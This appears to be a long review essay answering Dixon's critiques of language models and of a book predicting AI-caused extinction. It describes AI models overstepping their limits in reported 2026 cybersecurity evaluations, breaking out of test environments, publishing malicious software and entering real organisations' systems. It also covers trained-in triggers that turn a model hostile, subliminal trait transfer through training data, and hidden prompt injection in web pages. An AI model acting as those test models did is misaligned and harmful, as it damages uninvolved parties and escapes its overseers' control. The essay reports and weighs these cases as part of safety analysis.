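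It is a good example of a model following the usual form of a school problem instead of the actual wording. But it is a single answer from one version of ChatGPT, which Dixon identifies only as the latest, so we can't infer an error rate from it. Many people would make the same mistake, and we would say that they had misread the question, not that they did not understand English. One puzzle cannot show what Dixon's conclusion would need, which is a pattern of mistakes that understanding rules out.

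Dixon presents the puzzle as support for Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, and calls himself "something of a Gary Marcus fan". Both hold that language models work statistically, don't know how things in the world relate to one another, and will not become generally intelligent by themselves. Unlike Dixon, Marcus expects artificial general intelligence to arrive someday. In World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI “Reasoning”*, Marcus and the physicist Brian Greene discuss what it would take to build a machine that really reasons like a person.

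This difference limits how much Dixon can borrow from Marcus. Marcus objects to a particular design, and a better design could meet his objections. Dixon needs an argument that applies to every design, including those that do not use tokens. He recognized this gap, and ended the October article by asking what would happen if a model used words instead. The next part of the review is about whether any machine could have a mind.

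### Regurgitation, luck and the average

Dixon makes a more testable claim in the May 2024 article. He calls language models "regurgitation machines" that are not creative in the sense of seeing new and interesting connections. He attributes their apparent novelty to some randomness that developers add so that the same question does not always get the same reply. He says that rolling a pair of sixes five times in a row is surprising but not creative.

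The program running a model does usually pick each token at random, weighted by the probabilities the model gives to every possible next token. But a developer can turn this randomness off and always take the most likely token, and the model will still answer questions that nobody has asked before. A long run of lucky picks is also very unlikely. The chance of rolling five double sixes in a row is 1 in 36⁵, or about 1 in 60 million, and a mathematical proof may have hundreds of steps, any one of which can ruin it.

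Mathematics therefore makes a good test. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. On a large square grid with spacing 1, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at that distance, which makes about 2n pairs. If the spacing is 1/5, points one unit apart are five steps apart in a straight line or, because 3² + 4² = 5², three steps in one direction and four in the other. Each point away from the edge then has twelve such neighbours, which makes about 6n pairs. Finer grids give even more pairs, but the gain is slow. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that for large n the count would stay below n raised to any fixed power above 1, such as n^1.01.

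In May 2026 OpenAI published a disproof of the conjecture, which had stood for eighty years. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an unreleased model produced the disproof during an evaluation. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that within a week human researchers had adapted its core technique to disprove another major conjecture. They could not have done this if the disproof had been a lucky string of symbols.

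*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a later release, on 6 October, in which OpenAI published results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. By OpenAI's count, 63% of the 372 were full solutions, and 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Only 21% were counterexamples, the kind of result that best fits Dixon's picture of throwing things at a wall to see what sticks. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, solved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

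Some of these proofs do what Dixon said models cannot do. The mathematician Roman Sauer's favourite trick is to replace one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer says he found it in two of OpenAI's October solutions, to problems that "could not be farther apart", and calls the solutions "deeply creative". The trick came from human papers, so Dixon is right that models draw on what people have written. But mathematicians also apply known tricks in unexpected places, and we call that creativity.

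Dixon's description was fairer when he wrote it. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that even in early 2026, most AI help with Erdős's problems was enhanced literature search, and many of the other contributions combined existing theorems. Current models still have clear limits. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 hard problems that were open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem, and GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them. But this low success rate does not show that models make new connections only by accident.

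Dixon also says that models save what occurs most often and so hold on to the average. He cites research in which AI help improved poor writers' work more than good writers' work, but this finding does not show that the help was average. If a tool lifts everyone to 90 points out of 100, a writer who starts at 40 gains 50 points and one who starts at 80 gains 10, although the tool is better than both. Averaging earlier attempts also could not solve an open problem, since all of them failed.

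Dixon's argument is stronger when he warns that good performers get worse if they stop paying attention, and that models get worse as they are trained on more and more model-written text. In mathematics, a proof checker can reject invalid proofs, but nothing as reliable exists for essays, so prose could well become blander even as mathematical work improves.

The proofs do not show that a model has any experience of understanding what it proves. They also do not settle what people want from mathematics. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston, who said that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, wants mathematicians to stop asking what will happen to their subject and decide what they want to happen. Dixon said that hammers do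 not build houses, and people did choose the problems in these cases. But the model is much more than a hammer, because people did not find all the proofs.

### Hidden text and the Evans experiments

The December 2025 article ends with a security warning that everything in a conversation influences a model's next answer, sometimes wrongly. Dixon cites an example from the computer scientists Hila Gonen and Noah Smith, in which GPT-4o was told only that a man liked yellow and said he was a school bus driver. He then describes two more alarming experiments by Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher. In Dixon's telling, the right string of numbers gave one model a preference for owls, and dates in a prompt switched another from not wanting to kill people to making that its mission.

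The account of the owls is wrong in an important way, because the model changes through training, not through numbers typed into a chat. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) explains that researchers prompt one model to be obsessed with an animal and have it continue lists of ordinary numbers. They then train a second model on those lists, and it sometimes picks up the obsession, although the lists never mention the animal. Dixon introduces the experiment by saying that tokens are strings of numbers, which seems to confuse a token's internal coordinates with the ordinary numerals in the lists. The paper's title also attributes the effect to LoRA, a method of further training that adjusts a small add-on instead of the whole network.

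In the experiment with dates, a prompt did set off the change, but only in a model that Evans's team had already trained further. Dixon admits that the procedure was "a bit more complex" than he describes, and the further training matters because it limits who could carry out such an attack. Someone who only sends a message to a chatbot cannot retrain it, so the danger comes from people who can train a model or slip material into its training data.

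Dixon imagines a document containing characters that a human reader cannot see, or an AI agent that comes across a planted string while carrying out tasks for its user. An attacker can hide an ordinary English instruction in a web page, and an agent that reads the page may follow it. The attack works because the model responds to what the instruction means, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that it handles only meaningless tokens. Dixon's warning is still sound, and it is a good reason to restrict what an agent can do with a user's money, files and passwords after it has read something written by a stranger.

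## Why does Dixon reject the case that AI will kill everyone?

Dixon argues that an AI would need goals to kill everyone, that having goals requires a mind, and that no machine can have one. He made this case in October 2025, in the four-part review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The argument about tokens comes in the second part, but in the third he grants, for the sake of argument, that language models capture meaning, and says this makes no difference.

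### What the book argues

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Soares is its president. According to Dixon, Yudkowsky first wanted to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI, then decided that such an AI would have to share human values, and by 2020 had lost hope of solving that problem in time. In Mind Matters, Dixon reduces the book to three claims:

1. Developers grow modern AI instead of crafting it, so nobody knows what is going on inside.
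2. People who grow something lose control over what it becomes.
3. The resulting "alien minds" will develop desires and goals of their own, and humanity will die as collateral damage.

Soares said something close to this in *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview. He said that AIs are "grown rather than crafted" and that we would "die as a side effect" of AIs pursuing other things. When ChatGPT flattered its users too much, he said, OpenAI had no line of code to correct, so it told the model to stop, which largely did not work.

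Dixon's summary of the argument about control leaves out an important part. He says the authors point to evolution, which could have gone another way if random events had been different. They do mention chance, but AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) also describes a more specific argument. Natural selection favoured people who found energy-rich food by giving them a taste for sugar. That taste served them well until they could make sweeteners with no energy in them. In the same way, the authors argue, rewarding an AI for helpful behaviour may give it some other drive that happens to produce helpful behaviour during training. Developers would see good results whichever drive the AI had, so they could not tell from those results which one they had produced.

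Dixon's version makes the loss of control sound like bad luck. The book argues that it is the normal result of this kind of training, and a reply to the book has to address that claim.

### Does a goal need a self?

In the third part, Mind Matters' *Can an AI Really Develop a Mind of Its Own?*, Dixon begins by saying that neither he nor Yudkowsky and Soares are philosophers of mind. He then argues from common sense that a mind needs at least self-awareness, and that "desires and goals require a sense of self". Borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, he says there must be something that it is like to be you, having a desire.

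This is plausible for desires, since being thirsty feels like something, but much less plausible for goals. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had no goal by Dixon's definition, yet it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching for moves that led towards a win.

Yudkowsky and Soares use "want" in a sense that fits Deep Blue. *Learning to Want*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that an AI wants something if it "will behave as though it wants things". Such an AI steers reliably towards some outcome, anticipates obstacles and adapts when circumstances change, whether or not it has feelings. Dixon's objection depends on a different definition, and he does not discuss this one. If he would rather keep the word "goal" for creatures with selves, Yudkowsky and Soares can use another word without changing their argument.

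Another page, *The Road to Wanting*, builds the idea up from simple cases. A thermostat keeps a house between 70°F and 74°F, but if its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will run the heater forever. A digger wasp checks her burrow before dragging a cricket inside. When the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket away during the check, the wasp dragged it back and checked again, forty times. Wasps from another colony took the cricket straight in after two or three repetitions. *The Road to Wanting* speculates that a beaver can do more, picturing a dam without leaks and trying different twigs when the first ones break. Each animal copes with more kinds of obstacle than the one before, and the comparison doesn't depend on what any of them feels.

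The idea is older than the book. In *Intentions*, a section of *The Society of Mind*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky described a goal as a representation of an outcome plus a mechanism that keeps working until that outcome is achieved. He thought it futile to ask whether such a machine "really" wants anything.

*How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, also from the supplement, argues that an AI has to behave like this to do hard tasks. To find a cure for ageing, an AI has to plan experiments, notice which ones fail and keep going. Companies will train AIs to persist because they want the cure. A good objection that doesn't depend on consciousness is that a system could be excellent at working out which action would achieve any goal you name without pursuing a goal itself. But companies also sell agents that carry out the actions, and an agent has to pursue a goal.

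### The authors also expect nobody to be home

Dixon's third article ends with the line "There's no one home; it's just a machine." Yudkowsky and Soares largely agree. In *Are you saying machines will become conscious?* they answer "not necessarily" and say that the book does not discuss the subject. Their best guess is that today's AIs are probably not conscious. They expect that a superintelligence would not be conscious either, but they are less sure of this than that it would cause human extinction. *Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare* describes the AIs they fear as "mighty but hollow systems".

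They reason that different mechanisms can do the same job. A robot arm, for example, works without the blood that a human arm needs. A sneeze has a characteristic feeling, but the muscles that produce the sneeze are separate from whatever produces the feeling. They suspect that thinking is similar, and that a machine could plan without the experience that accompanies planning in people.

The examples do not prove this. Deep Blue only played chess, and AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reasoner that is also cited, would need infinite computing power. Planning in the open world may require some kind of experience, but Dixon would have to show both that it does and that machines cannot have experience. The article argues only for the second. His claim that models cannot reason would help him here, if it were true, because a system that cannot reason cannot plan a catastrophe. But that claim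 is about ability, and the mathematical proofs of 2026 are strong evidence against it.

Dixon's complaint also appeared that same month in a post called "Computers Don't Want" on the computer science blog Computational Complexity (2025). One reader replied by asking whether human brains do something fundamentally different from computation. If they don't, computation can produce things that at least strongly appear to have goals. If they do, what is the mechanism? Dixon does think the mind is more than a computation, but he had promised to argue on materialist terms, which assume that matter is all there is, so he needs to answer the reader's question on those terms.

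### Could matter produce a machine mind?

Dixon says materialists have two dominant accounts of the mind. One is emergence, which he says is "generally known as epiphenomenalism". He describes it as the view that the mind is a by-product of the brain, that we only think we are conscious, and that goals are labels we attach to actions that were going to happen anyway.

Philosophers treat these as three different views. Emergence means a whole has properties its parts lack, and such properties can have effects. No single car is a traffic jam, but a traffic jam makes people late. Epiphenomenalism is the more specific claim that the brain causes experiences but experiences cause nothing, just as a steam engine's whistle does not help turn the wheels. Epiphenomenalists think we really are conscious, unlike illusionists, who think we only seem to be. A materialist can accept emergence and reject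 the other two views.

AI would be no safer if human goals were only labels, as in the view Dixon describes. People have built cities and fought wars, and on this view they did so without real goals. Dixon says that human action "was going to take place, label or no label". An AI without real goals could do as much damage as people have.

Dixon also argues that machines cannot have minds because babies are conscious before they learn anything, so consciousness cannot come from learned patterns. He concludes that it must come from the organic material of the brain and how it is arranged, which a machine lacks. But a newborn's brain already has an elaborate organisation that it did not learn. That organisation might be what matters, which leaves open whether another material could have it too.

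Functionalists think it could, because they define a mental state by what causes it, how it interacts with other states and what behaviour it leads to. Pain, for instance, is whatever state is typically caused by injury and typically makes a creature protect itself and avoid the cause in future. The material is secondary, just as a clock can have brass wheels or a quartz crystal. Functionalism is one of the most widely held materialist views and the one most favourable to machine minds, so leaving it out is the biggest gap in Dixon's article. Yudkowsky and Soares take a similar position when they say silicon could in principle have what makes humans valuable.

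Functionalism has serious critics. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who follows rules for answering questions in Chinese without understanding a word of it, and argued that a computer running a program is in the same position. Dixon could have used this argument, because it covers every program. *Machine wanting* (2013), a paper in a philosophy of biology journal, also lends his case some support. It argues that wants are physical things, so a machine of pure logic will never have any. But it goes on to propose a physical structure that all goal-directed systems share, which seems more likely to help engineers build machines that want things than to discourage them from trying.

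The other materialist account Dixon considers is panpsychism, which holds that consciousness is a basic feature of all matter, although many panpsychists adopted the view because they thought standard materialism could not explain experience. He mentions the philosopher David Chalmers, who once entertained the idea that a thermostat might be conscious. Dixon replies that nobody has shown that the electrons in a computer are arranged in the right way to form a mind. He also discusses the idea that brains pick up consciousness as a radio picks up a broadcast, and finds no evidence that a computer could do the same.

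Dixon is right that even if every particle has a trace of experience, it does not follow that a data centre has a point of view. He is also right that every mind we have good evidence for comes with a brain. These are reasons to doubt that machines are conscious, but they do not prove that machines cannot be. The article mostly refers to "leaps of faith", but the summary of it under the fourth part goes further than the arguments support, saying that Dixon can show "why it is not possible" for a machine to develop a mind.

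### What ELIZA shows

Dixon explains the appeal of the book with a story from 1966. Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. It found patterns in what the user typed and turned them into questions, so a sentence about "my mother" could come back as a question about "your mother". Weizenbaum's secretary reportedly asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Weizenbaum later wrote that short exposure to the program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

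The warning is a good one, and it applies even more to language models, which learn from an enormous amount of human conversation. Yudkowsky and Soares give the same warning in *Will AIs have human-like emotions?*, where they call it foolish to attribute wants to a model just because it is good at imitating people. They also warn against "mechanomorphism", the opposite mistake of assuming that anything made of mechanical parts must be rigid and thoughtless.

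We can learn from ELIZA that conversation is poor evidence of a mind, but not much about programs that take actions. If an AI agent breaks into a company's database, the company has the same problem whether its staff think of the agent as a person or a script.

### When test models broke into real systems

The book already had a small example of such a program. According to the retelling in AI Frontiers, OpenAI's model o1 had to retrieve files by breaking into computers in a test, but a programmer's mistake had left one of the servers off. The model found an open port, started the server and finished the job. Dixon does not discuss the case in his review.

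Much more serious cases followed in 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic (September 2026) reported a fourth incident and published a long analysis in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

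In the worst of the four, Claude Mythos 5 had to obtain a secret from a fictional company. According to its instructions, it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Over nearly 1,900 actions, the model tried one email provider after another and looked for money to pay for a phone number. It eventually published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a real security company's database.

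Anthropic then replayed parts of the run with changes. Stronger hints that the outside systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but did not make it attack less. Telling it outright that the target was on the public internet did stop it from uploading the software by its original route. A reminder to stay within the task stopped 90% of replays when it came right before the model's next step, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

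The model kept finding ways around obstacles, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares mean by steering, and it harmed people who had nothing to do with the test. These incidents make it hard to maintain Dixon's view that an AI must have a self before it can have harmful goals, though he wrote before they happened.

They are still a long way from the book's conclusion. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight. People had asked the models to hack something, with the usual safeguards turned off. Another model stopped its attack when it recognised that its surroundings were real, although replays suggested that this was partly luck. The book predicts drives that nobody asked for, and the closest behaviour here was recklessness in pursuing an assigned goal. Evidence about consciousness would not answer any of the three questions that Lawfare's review of the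 book lists as open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in taking over, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman one.

The incidents also don't show whether the models are conscious. Anthropic first said that the models attacked because they believed the targets were simulated, and later regretted relying on the models' own statements. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the evidence piece by piece, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems, while the model in the original run clearly judged the systems to be real for about 1% of its actions. If it is this hard to establish what a model believes, its statements can hardly settle whether it feels anything. According to Commonweal, Chalmers also thinks machine consciousness would be hard to prove.

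### The harm Dixon worries about instead

The last part of the review, Mind Matters' *The Real Threat AI Poses to Us Is Created by Widespread Abuse*, argues that AI is dangerous because people misuse it and trust it too much. Dixon calls AI "a tool, nothing more".

One example is Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in January 2020 in front of his wife and young daughters. Facial recognition software had wrongly matched him to a shoplifter, and he spent more than thirty hours in jail. The city settled his lawsuit in 2024 for $300,000 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest people based on a face match alone. In April 2025, software misidentified another man, Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller than the suspect and had been twelve miles away. He spent two days in jail before the authorities dropped the case. Dixon sees a pattern in the fact that both men are black.

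Dixon also cites two law firms that filed briefs with AI-generated references to cases that did not exist. In May 2025 Michael Wilner, a retired judge overseeing part of the lawsuit in California, ordered the firms to pay the other side about $31,000. Wilner had found the references persuasive, or at least intriguing, until he tried to look them up. Courts have since caught many other lawyers doing the same.

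These are clear cases of misplaced trust. In each, somebody could easily have checked the machine's output and did not. The Detroit settlement shows that better rules can help, and such rules don't depend on any theory of the mind.

The case that opens the article is different. Dixon states as fact that ChatGPT encouraged the teenager Adam Raine, who died by suicide in April 2025. This is an allegation in a lawsuit his parents filed against OpenAI that August, and OpenAI denied responsibility in its reply. If the allegation is true, the problem went beyond someone trusting a tool too much, because the product also behaved in a way its makers did not intend. That is the authors' complaint about AI that people grow.

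### Do present harms count against future ones?

Dixon accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of ignoring such harms, and compares them to magicians who misdirect their audience. But in an interview published the same month, Soares discussed reports of chatbots driving users to psychosis or suicide. He said it would be silly to conclude from some bad effects that AI is bad. He was mainly interested in the fact that the chatbots kept behaving this way after their makers had tried to stop them. So Soares does not overlook the victims, though Dixon can fairly say that he treats them mainly as evidence for something else.

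A present harm is not evidence that a future one is imaginary. Cars, for example, kill people in crashes and also warm the climate. Present and future harms can compete for money and attention, and Dixon would have a strong complaint if worry about extinction had delayed rules on facial recognition, but the review gives no example of this. Some measures would help with both problems, including the testing and licensing of autonomous machines that Dixon proposed in 2020.

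Dixon is also more certain than his argument justifies. He writes that nobody knows if or when superintelligence will arrive, and then that no superintelligent AI is going to destroy humanity. Soares has stopped paying into his retirement account because he does not expect the world to be around, and Dixon advises him to start again. Saving for retirement does not require Dixon's certainty. It is sensible even if the risk is substantial, because the money matters only in futures where people survive.

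For everyone else, Dixon offers two guidelines. The first is that appropriate technology makes us better people and does not eliminate us. This is a useful test for a hiring program or a police department, but it needs more detail to settle hard cases, such as a driverless taxi that eliminates a driver's job but may also save a pedestrian's life.

Dixon's second guideline is to speak up for humans, whom he thinks Silicon Valley has come to hold in contempt. He argues that any person can do a bewildering variety of tasks, while AIs "must be tuned to specific uses". That contrast was already doubtful in 2025 and has weakened since. It is also a risky basis for human worth, which would then shrink with every new model. Dixon's other example is better. When he cut his thumb clearing up after breakfast, he bandaged it and carried on, because a body can heal itself. People do not have to outperform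 a machine to matter, because they have lives that can go well or badly for them. A machine has no such life if Dixon is right that it isn't conscious.
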